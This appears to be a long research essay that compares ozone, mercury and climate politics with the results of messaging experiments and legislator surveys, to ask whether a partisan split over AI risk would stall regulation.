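Strategists who fear a partisan split over AI risk assume that such a split stalls action. The American climate fight alone isn't enough to test that assumption, because publicity, a partisan split and an expensive remedy occurred together. Other pollutants and other countries are useful comparisons because they had only some of these.

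### Ozone: two alarms and a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields people from dangerous ultraviolet light. Refrigerators and foam insulation contained CFCs, but about half of the world's supply went into aerosol products.

DuPont, which owned more than half of the American capacity to make CFCs, responded much as oil companies later would. It asked Congress to wait two or three years for better science and warned that industries tied to CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans (Maxwell and Briscoe, *There's Money in the Air*, 1997). It also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat.

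The public acted before the federal government did. Oregon banned CFCs in aerosols, and legislators in a dozen states introduced bills. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced at a press conference that it would phase CFCs out of its sprays, and other big brands followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The federal ban on nonessential aerosol uses came in 1978 (Morrisette 1989, *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion*), after demand had started to fall. Publicity helped, partly because people could act on it by buying a different deodorant.

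Then progress stopped for several years. By 1980, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed restricting other uses of CFCs, the public had lost interest, and Maxwell and Briscoe think the industry hardly needed the lobbying group it had just formed. The National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of eventual ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent. DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes because customers wouldn't pay more for them while CFCs were still available. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the drop in CFC use in spray cans.

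In 1985 British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Researchers still disagreed about its cause, but a "hole" attracted more attention than a gradual decline in ozone ever had. DuPont's scientists concluded in 1986 that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone under almost every scenario they tested, and the company expected strict American rules. That September it announced support for international limits.

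DuPont also had a commercial motive. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too much capacity, so CFC prices had barely kept up with inflation for more than a decade. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies could make them. But customers would switch only if governments restricted CFCs everywhere, including in Europe, where DuPont's competitors were still selling them for spray cans. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) notes that people often cite the resulting treaty as one of the clearest examples of business influence on environmental negotiations.

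Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987, and agreed to halve production of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. The U.S. Senate approved it 83–0 the following March, and every member of the United Nations has since ratified it.

The invention of substitutes for CFCs made political action easier because governments no longer had to rely so heavily on scientific certainty, as the environmental news site Dialogue Earth argues. But DuPont had shelved its substitutes until regulation looked likely, and it looked likely largely because the public was alarmed. The first alarm had also unintentionally made CFCs less profitable, so a decade later DuPont had less to lose by giving them up.

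A later amendment to the protocol suggests that the industry's position mattered a lot. Many of the substitutes were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, amended the protocol to phase HFCs down as well. Although this was a climate measure and American politics was deeply divided over climate by then, the Senate approved the amendment 69–27 in September 2022, with 21 Republicans in favor. Five weeks earlier, President Biden had signed a climate law that no Republican had voted for. American chemical companies had replacements for HFCs ready to sell, and they lobbied for the amendment.

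### Mercury was neither quiet nor bipartisan

The LessWrong commenter who contrasted mercury with carbon in 2013 was right that the Obama administration had limited mercury from power plants, through a rule the EPA announced in December 2011. But people did write letters about the rule. The EPA received hundreds of thousands of comments, many of them form letters organized by environmental groups.

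The parties also divided over the rule. In June 2012 the Senate voted 53 to 46 against a resolution to kill it, with five senators from each party siding with the other. The gap between the parties was about 80 points, compared with 78 points on the Waxman-Markey climate bill three years earlier.

The rule's later history depended largely on who was president. Most of the dates below come from *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards* (Hart-Curran, 2026) and an EPA fact sheet (2023).

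| Year | President | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | Obama (D) | The EPA publishes limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants from power plants |
| 2015 | Obama (D) | The Supreme Court rules that the EPA should have considered the cost before deciding to regulate |
| 2016 | Obama (D) | The EPA considers the cost and decides that regulation is still justified |
| 2020 | Trump (R) | The EPA reverses that decision but leaves the limits in force |
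| 2023 | Biden (D) | The EPA reverses it again |
| 2024 | Biden (D) | The EPA tightens the limits |
| 2026 | Trump (R) | The EPA repeals the 2024 changes and returns to the 2012 limits |

*EPA undoes Trump-era power plant rollback* (Reilly, 2023) called the fight over power plant air toxics rules a "quixotic and clamorous regulatory saga". In February 2026, the EPA announced the latest repeal as part of reversing "Democrats' War on Beautiful Clean Coal" (EPA, 2026). Twenty environmental and health groups sued in March, according to JD Supra's *EPA Rolls Back Power Plant Air Toxics Updates*.

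The original limits survived all of this. The EPA's *Final Rule* (2026), the Trump administration's fact sheet on the repeal, calls them "highly effective" and credits them with sharply reducing pollution. Coal plants emitted 90 percent less mercury in 2021 than before the rule, though some of that drop came from plants that closed because natural gas was cheaper. Hart-Curran reports the EPA's estimate that, after the repeal, power plants will emit 23 percent more mercury in 2030 than they would have under the 2024 rule.

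Two things seem to have protected the 2012 limits. Congress had given the EPA authority over toxic pollutants in 1990, when large majorities of both parties still supported clean air laws, so the agency didn't need Congress to vote again. The courts also left the limits in force after the 2015 ruling, so power companies kept installing the equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Mercury and Air Toxics Regulations*, when the coal company Westmoreland later sued, three utilities and several makers of pollution controls asked to join the case against the company. By then, the utilities had already paid for the equipment and the manufacturers had earned money selling it.

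So mercury is a better example of lasting government progress on a divided issue than of quiet work. It helped that coal plants could afford the remedy.

### The view from other countries

The strategists' case depends heavily on the United States, as one LessWrong commenter complained. The commenter said that climate is a bipartisan issue in most countries, and that polarization had hardly affected results.

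The first claim has some support. In 2016 psychologists at the University of Queensland surveyed people in 25 countries and territories about their politics and whether they doubted that humans were causing climate change. A correlation of 0 would mean that left-right views and doubt were unrelated, and 1 that they matched perfectly.

| Country | Correlation between right-wing views and climate doubt |
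| --- | --- |
| United States | 0.44 |
| Australia | 0.30 |
| Canada | 0.16 |
| Britain | 0.08 |
| France | 0.01 |
| Germany | −0.04 |
| India | −0.20 |

In India, people on the left were more doubtful about climate change. The psychologists also tested four other measures of people's outlook, including individualism and belief in conspiracies. The United States had the highest correlation on all five measures, but they found no significant relationship in about three-quarters of all the tests. The link between conservative views and doubt tended to be stronger in countries with high carbon emissions per person. They suggested that where fossil fuel interests are larger, companies have more reason to spread doubt and voters more reason to believe it.

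The samples were small, with roughly 160 people per country after excluding those who failed an attention check. Each correlation could easily be off by 0.15, so the survey may have missed a modest divide in Britain. Still, the results give little support to the idea that conservatives naturally reject climate science, or that publicity must make them do so.

Britain is an especially useful case because its campaign was highly public. In 2005 two Friends of the Earth activists, Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams, drafted a bill committing the country to cut emissions. Members of Parliament from the three main parties introduced it that July. Friends of the Earth promoted the bill through a campaign called the Big Ask, with help from more than 100 other organizations and the singer Thom Yorke, according to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025).

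The Labour government resisted. But David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, wanted to improve his party's image, and in September 2006 he endorsed the campaign and published his own bill. A former aide to David Miliband, the environment secretary, remembers Miliband saying that Labour couldn't be the only major party opposed to a bill. In October 2008, 465 MPs voted for the Climate Change Act and five, all Conservatives, voted against it.

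The American parties had also competed for the climate issue in 1988, but through speeches, while British politicians competed over a law. The law set a binding target for 2050, required a limit on emissions for each five-year period, and created an independent committee to advise on the limits. Theresa May's Conservative government raised the target to net zero in 2019, amid a new surge of public concern.

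The consensus has since broken. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act if her party won power, which May called a "catastrophic mistake", The Independent reported. In 2021 Parliament had handled the previous five-year limit in a committee, without a full debate in the House of Commons, according to *Analysis* by ECIU, a British energy think tank. The next limit went to a contested vote on June 24, 2026, and passed 329–93. All 85 Conservatives who voted opposed it, as did six of the eight MPs from Reform UK, a populist party further to the right (the other two were absent), according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026).

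*Cop out?* (Paul, 2026) attributes the cooling to the cost of living, which has displaced the environment among voters' concerns. But the official estimate of the cost of net zero had been falling. It was about 1 percent of national income when Parliament passed the act, and by 2025 the advisory committee put the net cost at 0.2 percent, or roughly £70 per person a year. An energy researcher told Carbon Brief that high gas prices were the main reason energy was expensive. Voters with large bills, however, may not distinguish the effect of gas prices from that of climate policy.

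Party competition probably contributed too. Cameron was trying to attract voters who cared about the environment. Badenoch faces competition from Reform, which was leading the polls when she made her promise. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) counted 45 false or misleading claims in Reform's statements on climate and energy.

An early agreement between the parties can end, even after 17 years, but Britain made lasting changes in that time. It closed its last coal power station in 2024, and its wind farms would remain if a future government repealed the Climate Change Act.

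Other countries have had reversals much closer to the American kind. Australia's Labor government introduced a price on carbon in 2012, and a conservative government abolished it two years later. In Canada, Conservatives campaigned against the carbon tax on fuel until a Liberal prime minister, Mark Carney, ended it in 2025. He kept the carbon price for industry, which most voters never saw.

### The bill for the American split

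After the Senate gave up on cap-and-trade in 2010, Congress passed no broad climate law for 12 years. This delay may be the most serious harm from the partisan split, although the split wasn't its only cause. Forty-four House Democrats had voted against the 2009 bill, and an expensive climate bill would have had trouble passing even in a less divided Congress.

In the meantime, presidents acted on their own authority, and their successors often reversed what they did. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Partly because of the split, negotiators made the agreement's national emissions targets nonbinding, so that President Obama could join without a Senate vote. A treaty with binding targets would have needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

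Democrats finally passed the Inflation Reduction Act in August 2022, with Vice President Kamala Harris breaking a tie in the Senate. They expected it to direct about $370 billion to energy and climate, mostly through tax credits. In July 2025 Republicans cut much of it back in a law that also passed the Senate on a tie-breaking vote, from Vice President JD Vance.

| Part of the 2022 law | After the July 2025 law |
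| --- | --- |
| Credits for buying electric cars | Ended in September 2025 |
| Credits for rooftop solar, heat pumps and insulation that homeowners buy | Ended in December 2025 |
| Credits for wind and solar farms | Available only to projects that started construction by July 4, 2026, or enter service by the end of 2027 |
| Credits for nuclear and geothermal power and for batteries | Kept into the 2030s, with limits on Chinese involvement |
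| Credit for capturing carbon | Kept |
| Credits for making batteries and solar parts in American factories | Kept, with new limits |
| Fee on methane from oil and gas operations | Postponed to 2034 |

Some Democrats had hoped that local jobs would protect the law, since most of the new factories were in Republican-held districts. Eighteen House Republicans asked their leaders in 2024 not to repeal the energy credits hastily, but most of those still in the House voted for the 2025 law.

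The cuts were deepest for wind, solar and electric cars, the technologies that voters most associate with Democrats. Nuclear power and carbon capture kept their credits, and both had Republican supporters (oil companies can claim the carbon capture credit). The budget may also have mattered, since the credits for wind, solar and cars were among the most expensive and Republicans needed to pay for tax cuts.

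The reversals continued outside Congress. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from the 1992 framework convention, which senators of both parties had approved when it required little. In February the EPA revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, the legal basis for limiting emissions from cars. It had already proposed repealing the carbon limits for power plants and, at the same time, weakening the mercury rule, according to *EPA Loosens Rules Allowing Coal Plants to Release More Mercury* in Eos.

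"Stalls" therefore only partly describes what happened to federal policy, which advanced when Democrats held power and retreated when they lost it. The parts that survived generally had a company to defend them or were already built.

### What public concern helped to build

Much of the climate movement's effect was outside Washington, so a list of repeals makes it look less successful than it was. When Britain passed its climate act in 2008, four countries had a framework climate law. Carbon Brief now counts 69, and laws in New Zealand, Canada and Nigeria explicitly followed the British model. National net-zero targets covered about 1 percent of the world's emissions in June 2019 and around three-quarters by late 2025.

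Setting a target doesn't by itself reduce emissions, but British campaigners could use theirs in court. The High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans for meeting its limits were unlawful.

Public concern also helped make clean energy cheap. In 2000 a German government that included the Green Party guaranteed generous prices to anyone who sold solar power to the grid. German demand encouraged Chinese manufacturers to expand, and panel prices collapsed as they expanded. China now installs more renewable capacity than the rest of the world combined, according to *Notes from the other existential risk*, which is a large part of why researchers have dropped some of the worst warming scenarios.

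The climate movement doesn't deserve all the credit for this. The German Greens grew largely out of protests against nuclear power and nuclear weapons. Governments had funded solar research for satellites, and again after the oil shortages of the 1970s. China had its own reasons to build panels, such as increasing exports, reducing air pollution and relying less on imported fuel. Still, early buyers paid far more for solar power than for coal power, and they had little reason to unless they or their countries' voters cared about pollution.

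Another LessWrong commenter used this history to defend the strategists' worry, arguing that the world could withstand a partisan split on climate because the problem turned out to be easier than people had feared and needed less help from governments. If making AI safe is expensive and requires a lot of government support, a split would do more damage. The German subsidies suggest that climate needed substantial government support at first, but the broader point seems right. A divided country can still adopt a technology once it is cheap, but a costly restraint lasts only if each newly elected government keeps it.

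### The quiet climate movement that nobody observed

Nobody knows what a quiet climate movement would have achieved, because none existed. Measuring the harm done by publicity would require comparing the actual United States with one where scientists and lobbyists spent decades trying to persuade officials without Hansen's hearing, Gore's film or the school strikes.

The comparisons in this section are limited evidence, since each case differs from American climate politics in several ways at once. A few companies made most CFCs and could profit from the substitutes. Mercury emissions could be cut with an affordable filter, under a law already in place. Britain had lost most of its coal industry before 2008, and its government can normally pass a law with a bare majority in the Commons. Any of these differences might explain the better results. Grundmann (2018) notes in *Ozone and climate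 governance* that several commentators have treated the Montreal Protocol as significant for climate policy, and asks how comparable the two cases are.

The years before 1988 come closest to a test of working quietly on climate change. President Johnson's science advisers described the danger of carbon dioxide in 1965, and a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated in 1979 that doubling its concentration in the air would warm the planet by about 3 degrees Celsius. For more than 20 years, the subject stayed mostly among experts and officials, and the government funded research but set no limits on emissions. That result is discouraging, but the test wasn't fair, because the warming was hard to detect, the alternatives to fossil fuels were expensive, and few people were lobbying for limits even in private.

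Quiet work did better later, once climate change had public attention. In December 2015 Congress extended the tax credits for wind and solar power in a large spending bill, as part of a bargain that also ended a ban on oil exports. In December 2020 it passed a phase-down of HFCs in much the same way. Few voters noticed either measure. But many of the Democrats who bargained for them represented people who had been hearing about climate change for decades, so the deals don't show how much quiet work would have achieved if the public had never heard the warning.

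## Experiments on messages, messengers and party cues

Comparing countries or pollutants can't isolate the effect of a single message, because they differ in too many other ways. A randomized experiment can, on a small scale. Researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, give a control group something irrelevant or nothing to read, and then ask everyone the same questions. If the groups are large enough, any sizable difference in their answers can be attributed to the message.

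### The same policy from either party

*Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman, 2018) reports a 2014 experiment on party cues with a national panel of Americans. Each person read about either cap-and-trade, which has a history as a Democratic idea, or a revenue-neutral carbon tax, where the government taxes emissions and gives the money back. The carbon tax is closer to conservative principles. The researchers also varied which party they said supported the policy. In the carbon tax version, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Social psychologists explore partisanship in environmental policy*, some people read that Republicans backed the tax and Democrats opposed it, and others read the reverse.

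Democrats and Republicans both favored their own party's proposal and devalued the other party's, whether the policy was a carbon tax or cap-and-trade. The researchers also interviewed four former members of Congress and concluded that politicians judge policies the same way, according to the summary in the Association for Psychological Science's *Perspectives on Psychological Science*. The sponsor of a carbon tax shouldn't have mattered to conservative voters if they objected only to the content of climate policies.

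The result is weaker evidence for the backlash that Merkley and Stecula described, in which Republicans turn against a cause because Democrats promote it. In each description, one party supported the tax and the other opposed it. Republicans who read that Democrats backed the tax therefore also read that their own party opposed it, and may simply have followed their own party.

People also exaggerated how much party loyalty swayed everyone else. In a follow-up article, Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) argued that differences in belief about the climate explain only part of the opposition to climate policy, and that this exaggeration and putting party before policy explain much of the rest. So a Republican who is convinced that AI is dangerous might still oppose a law to control AI because Democrats wrote it, or because other Republicans seem to oppose it. Campaigners who have evidence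 that many Republicans support the law can use it to counter the second reason.

### How a message can raise support and widen the gap

An invented example shows why the average effect of a message can mislead campaigners. Suppose half of all voters are Democrats and half are Republicans. Before any campaign, 60 percent of the Democrats and 50 percent of the Republicans support a law requiring safety tests for advanced AI. Campaigners then test each of three messages on a separate random group of voters.

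| Invented message | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Average | Party gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 50% | 55% | 10 points |
| "Democrats in Congress propose this law" | 80% | 44% | 62% | 36 points |
| "Scientists propose this law" | 72% | 52% | 62% | 20 points |
| "Members of both parties propose this law" | 66% | 58% | 62% | 8 points |

All three messages raise average support by seven points, but reporting only the average would hide their different effects on each party. The message about Democrats more than triples the party gap and turns a few Republicans against the law. The message about scientists doubles the gap because it persuades more Democrats than Republicans, but it turns no one against the law.

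Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of the message depends on who reads it. Let D be 1 for a Democrat and 0 for a Republican, and let C be 1 for someone who read that Democrats proposed the law and 0 for someone who read nothing. Then the percentage in favor is:

50 + 10D − 6C + 26(D × C)

The cue's effect is −6 points among Republicans and +20 points among Democrats. The difference between these effects, 26 points, is the interaction, and it widens the party gap from 10 points to 36.

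The best message depends on what the campaigners need. In a statewide ballot measure, all three would win the same number of votes. If the law can't pass without the votes of Republican senators, the first message is a bad choice, because it leaves most Republican voters opposed.

### Telling people that scientists agree

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, tested a message that didn't mention a political party. They asked 1,104 Americans to estimate what percentage of climate scientists agree that people are causing climate change. Most participants then saw the true figure, about 97 percent, as plain text, a pie chart or a metaphor. Afterwards everyone answered the same questions again. The message raised estimates by 12.8 percentage points compared with the control group. Republicans responded more strongly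 than Democrats, perhaps partly because Democrats started with higher estimates and had less room to raise them.

The researchers call perceived agreement a "gateway" to other beliefs, but the effect shrinks at every step. Multiplying their published coefficients along the chain turns a 12.8-point rise in perceived agreement into about 1.5 points more belief that the climate is changing, 1.9 points more belief that people are causing it, 1.3 points more worry, and only about half a point more support for action on a 100-point scale. Support rose by 1.7 points between the two rounds of questions, but that figure doesn't subtract any change in the control group. The later steps are also less certain than the first, because the researchers randomized only the message and couldn't randomize people's worry.

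Outside a laboratory, consensus messages also face opposition. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017), in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, included an opposing message in their experiment. They recruited 2,167 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Some saw text from a real petition, which claimed that more than 31,000 American scientists had found no evidence of catastrophic warming from carbon dioxide. Others, before seeing it, read a warning that politically motivated groups try to make scientists look divided.

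| What people read | Change in perceived agreement, everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consensus message | +19.7 points | +15.8 | +23.0 |
| Petition | −9.0 points | −9.1 | −9.0 |
| Consensus message, then petition | −0.5 points | +0.6 | −8.0 |
| Consensus message, short warning, then petition | +6.5 points | +4.5 | +6.9 |

On its own, the consensus message moved Republicans about seven points more than Democrats. When the petition followed it, Democrats ended up where they had started and Republicans ended up lower, so the gap between them widened instead of narrowing. This reversal is only suggestive. The sample included just 390 Republicans, split into six groups of about 65, so a figure like −8 could easily be off by six points.

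The warning is one of the few direct tests of Baum's advice to prevent false beliefs instead of correcting them later. A short version of the warning preserved about a third of the consensus message's effect. A longer version preserved about two-thirds by pointing out that the petition's signatories included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls, and that fewer than 1 percent had a background in climate science.

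Later work supports the idea that false claims do more harm than misleading people about the fact in dispute. Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025), in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, reanalyzed two online studies with 207 and 755 Americans and found that misinformation lowered perceived agreement among scientists, which in turn reduced support for action. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change and GM* cites evidence that news reports, even accurate ones, also lower perceived agreement when they give skeptics too much space.

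AI campaigners can't borrow the 97 percent message, because AI researchers have no comparable consensus about extinction risk. Campaigners can truthfully say that the typical AI researcher sees some chance of extinction, but opponents can quote Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who dismisses that risk.

### Scientists together with ordinary citizens

Scientists looked like safe but weak messengers in the climate polls. *Mobilizing action* (2026) suggests that they are more persuasive when other groups join them. It describes four experiments by researchers at Boston College and Princeton, with about 55,000 Americans in total. In two of them, people chose between policies or products, including AI policies, vaccines and electric cars. The options differed in who supported or opposed them, and the possible supporters were scientists, fellow citizens, government bodies and private companies.

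People were especially likely to choose an option when scientists and ordinary citizens both backed it. This was true of supporters of both parties, even when government bodies and companies were opposed. The other two experiments measured real behavior and had similar results. One let people give part of a bonus payment to a data privacy nonprofit, and the other tested Facebook advertisements for energy-saving appliances.

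This is encouraging for anyone who wants to publicize AI risk without a politician. It also fits Van Boven and colleagues' finding that people care about what others seem to think. But AI came up only in the hypothetical choices, and "government bodies" is a much weaker cue than the name of a party, so voters who ignore a federal agency's opposition may still respond to Donald Trump's.

*Messages, frames and messengers*, a 2026 proposal by someone with more than ten years' experience in climate work, calls for an AI safety equivalent of Climate Outreach. This British organization uses audience research to give free advice on messages, and trains messengers those audiences trust.

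### Alarming messages in 63 countries

Hoel wanted AI campaigners to copy the climate movement's panic and outrage. The best test of alarm as a tactic is *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024). It compared eleven messages and exercises, all proposed by behavioral scientists, in one experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries. The control group read a passage of literature.

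One of the eleven was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, designed to produce negative emotions. The last of the four outcomes the researchers measured was a tedious task in which people searched for number combinations. Each page they completed, up to eight, paid for a real tree.

| Outcome | What worked best | Average gain over the control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
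| Belief in climate change | Making the problem feel closer | 2.3% |
| Support for climate policy | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share climate information online | The alarming message | 12.1% |
| Trees planted | Nothing | None |

The alarming message was clearly the most effective at increasing sharing, even among some skeptics. But among people with low to moderate belief in climate change, it reduced support for climate policy. It also reduced tree planting. A campaign that judged its posts by how widely they spread would choose the alarming message and might never notice that it was losing the people it most needed to persuade.

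Skeptics and Republicans are different groups, and most of these countries have no Republicans. But most Republicans in the United States don't attribute global warming to human activity, so a message that repels skeptics would probably widen the party gap there, much like the message about Democrats in the invented example.

The tree result is weaker evidence against alarm than it looks. The exercises that reduced planting were also the longest, so people may have planted fewer trees because they were impatient, not because they had lost hope. When the researchers adjusted for the time each exercise took, five of the eleven increased planting, including the one about scientific consensus, though some others still reduced it.

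The gains in belief and policy support were small partly because average belief was already about 86 out of 100, which left little room for improvement. The best exercises had much stronger effects on belief and policy support in the United States and other rich Western countries than they did worldwide.

Expert intuition was a poor guide to these effects. In a linked study, academics predicted changes in Americans' beliefs and policy support better than the general public did, but neither group could predict the effects on tree planting. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, another large comparison, found that telling people their carbon footprint didn't motivate them to act, though environmental agencies widely promote this method, which BP first popularized. AI campaigners who feel sure which warning will work should probably test it first.

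### Extinction compared with other harms from AI

In March 2026, Social Change Lab ran a preregistered randomized trial with 3,467 British adults, who read about harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. On the lab's index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to human relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score of any harm tested.

The lab planned to measure people's intentions as well as actions such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group, according to its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. The index seems to measure each harm against the most successful one, since the top harm scored exactly 100. If so, a score of 14 wouldn't mean that 14 percent of readers were willing to act.

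The index also may not show how much the messages differed. As a hypothetical example, if the index compared how many people each message persuaded, an environmental message that won over seven extra people in every hundred and an extinction message that won over one would score 100 and 14. They would get the same scores if they won over seven and one in every thousand. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, which shows that many Britons are willing to act, but that total doesn't distinguish between the messages.

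*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a study of messages with 1,063 respondents, also found that existential risk did worst. Jobs and children did best, although jobs finished well behind the environment in the British trial.

People may not act on the risks that worry them most. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a British study by a communications consultancy, concluded that safety, misuse, fraud and loss of control now concern the public and politicians more than jobs do. Loss of control is close to what strategists mean by AI risk. People may find that danger believable but see nothing useful they can do about it, whereas someone living near a planned data center can go to a meeting and object.

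Another possibility is that extinction is too abstract. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an earlier test of AI stories, in which the most compelling was a hypothetical one about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by an AI. People found it more compelling than stories taken from news reports. The post contrasts it with a well-known thought experiment about asking an AI to copy a strawberry exactly, where most readers would struggle to see the danger. Advocates may be able to talk about catastrophe effectively if they describe what happens to one person rather than to everyone.

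The British trial's results may not apply to American campaigners who want support from both parties. Warnings about environmental harms did best in Britain, but in the United States the environment is one of the issues that most divide the parties. A warning about AI's carbon emissions could divide Americans along the same party lines. A warning about electricity bills might avoid this, judging by how heavily voters rejected data centers this November.

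The order could also change with the news. During the trial, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok made headlines for producing fake nude images of real people, and anger about children's safety surged in participants' written answers.

### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics of the extinction warning say it distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Each participant saw five headlines about one subject, either AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

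The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms.

| Rating of AI's present harms | Study 1 (3,000 Americans) | Study 2 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | Study 3 (4,800 Americans) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
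| AI is capable of causing them (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| They are likely within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact would be large (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of these six figures is negative. It narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and it didn't reappear in the larger third study. Only the +0.18 clearly remained significant after the same correction. People in every group also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

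The title slightly overstates these mixed results, but they do count against the idea that hearing about extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses. They don't settle the whole complaint, because much of it is about scarce attention. A survey respondent can rate two dangers highly, but a newspaper has only one front page and a legislature has time for only a few AI bills. Critics with this concern would need evidence about how editors and legislators use their time.

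### From one reading to a campaign

Nearly all of these studies measured people's reactions to one message within minutes of reading it. A real campaign might reach the same person fifty times in a year. Van der Linden and colleagues expected repetition to strengthen their consensus message, which is plausible, but people may also get tired of a warning or forget it within days. An experiment that ends after one sitting can't show which of these happens.

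Saying that you would act is also much easier than acting. Social Change Lab's proposal listed this as a way its project could fail, since a message that works in a survey may not mobilize anyone outside it. Field trials come closer to real campaigning. For *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with the protest group Extinction Rebellion to show different messages and images to more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. They counted how many people clicked on links to local climate talks. Clicking a link is much less than attending a talk, but people did it without a researcher asking them a question.

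The AI message tests also gave people a warning without a reply, whereas American voters will hear from well-funded groups on both sides. Those who favor light regulation can test messages too. The subtitle of Teneo's study is "Winning the AI Argument in the UK", and much of its advice is for a technology sector that Teneo thinks has misread the public. Advocates for public-interest AI have their own research, such as FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), which tested metaphors, values and other frames with 8,255 Americans. Opposing messages can erase a warning's effect, as in the petition experiment, where a 20-point gain disappeared after people read one misleading document.

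These experiments also didn't include politicians. Van Boven and colleagues randomly assigned which party participants saw supporting a carbon tax. In a real campaign, politicians decide whether to adopt a cause, and a survey of voters can't show whether a more prominent warning about AI would lead a senator to take a side.

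## Legislator surveys and voter polls: how far AI has split by party

Members of Congress were voting along party lines on the environment long before their voters divided over global warming. If AI is following the climate path, a partisan split should appear among legislators first. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) looked for this split in state legislatures, which had started to regulate AI while Congress did very little.

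### A survey of state legislators

In December 2021 the three political scientists emailed an online survey to 7,355 state legislators. They got answers from 129 legislative offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2 percent. Nobody from California or Texas took part.

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 points |
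| Would support a law on privacy | 70% | 61% | 9 points |
| Prefer formal government regulation to lighter oversight | 67% | 38% | 29 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits: personalized recommendations | 53% | 48% | 5 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% | −3 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits: automating jobs | 30% | 18% | 12 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits: police use | 51% | 18% | 33 points |
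| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 points |

Most legislators in both parties took the risks seriously, and 65 percent of all those surveyed said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait. The parties disagreed more about what the government should do. Republicans mostly preferred informal oversight, and their support for expanding the government's capacity and expertise in AI was about 31 points lower than Democrats'. The widest gaps were over police and weapons, which the parties had disagreed about for decades.

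The survey is too small to show that the parties agreed on the other questions. Only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans answered, so a gap of less than roughly 18 points could easily be due to chance. Legislators who reply to an unexpected email about AI are also probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

### Four ways a new issue becomes partisan

Jacobson and her coauthors also examined the votes, hearings and testimony behind four cases of state AI regulation enacted between 2019 and 2022. They describe four "partisan triggers": how politicians define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who lobbies and testifies, and which established policy area the issue ends up in.

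Idaho is their example of how much the definition of the problem matters. In 2019 Chaney, a Republican legislator, sponsored a bill on the software that courts use to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. He wanted companies to show that their software was free of bias. Opponents said the racial bias he described didn't exist or was only theoretical. Chaney then argued that the public at least needed "to see inside the black box", and legislators removed the bias requirement. The bill still made companies open their records on the software to the public, with no exception for trade secrets. It passed the Republican-dominated legislature unanimously.

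A 2019 Illinois law, passed with support from both parties, required companies to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, an amendment added a reporting requirement. Employers that relied on AI alone to decide who got an in-person interview had to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended this as a minimal burden, but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against the amendment. It also brought racial bias into a debate that had been about privacy, so it is unclear from this case whether they objected to the reporting requirement or to the subject of racial bias.

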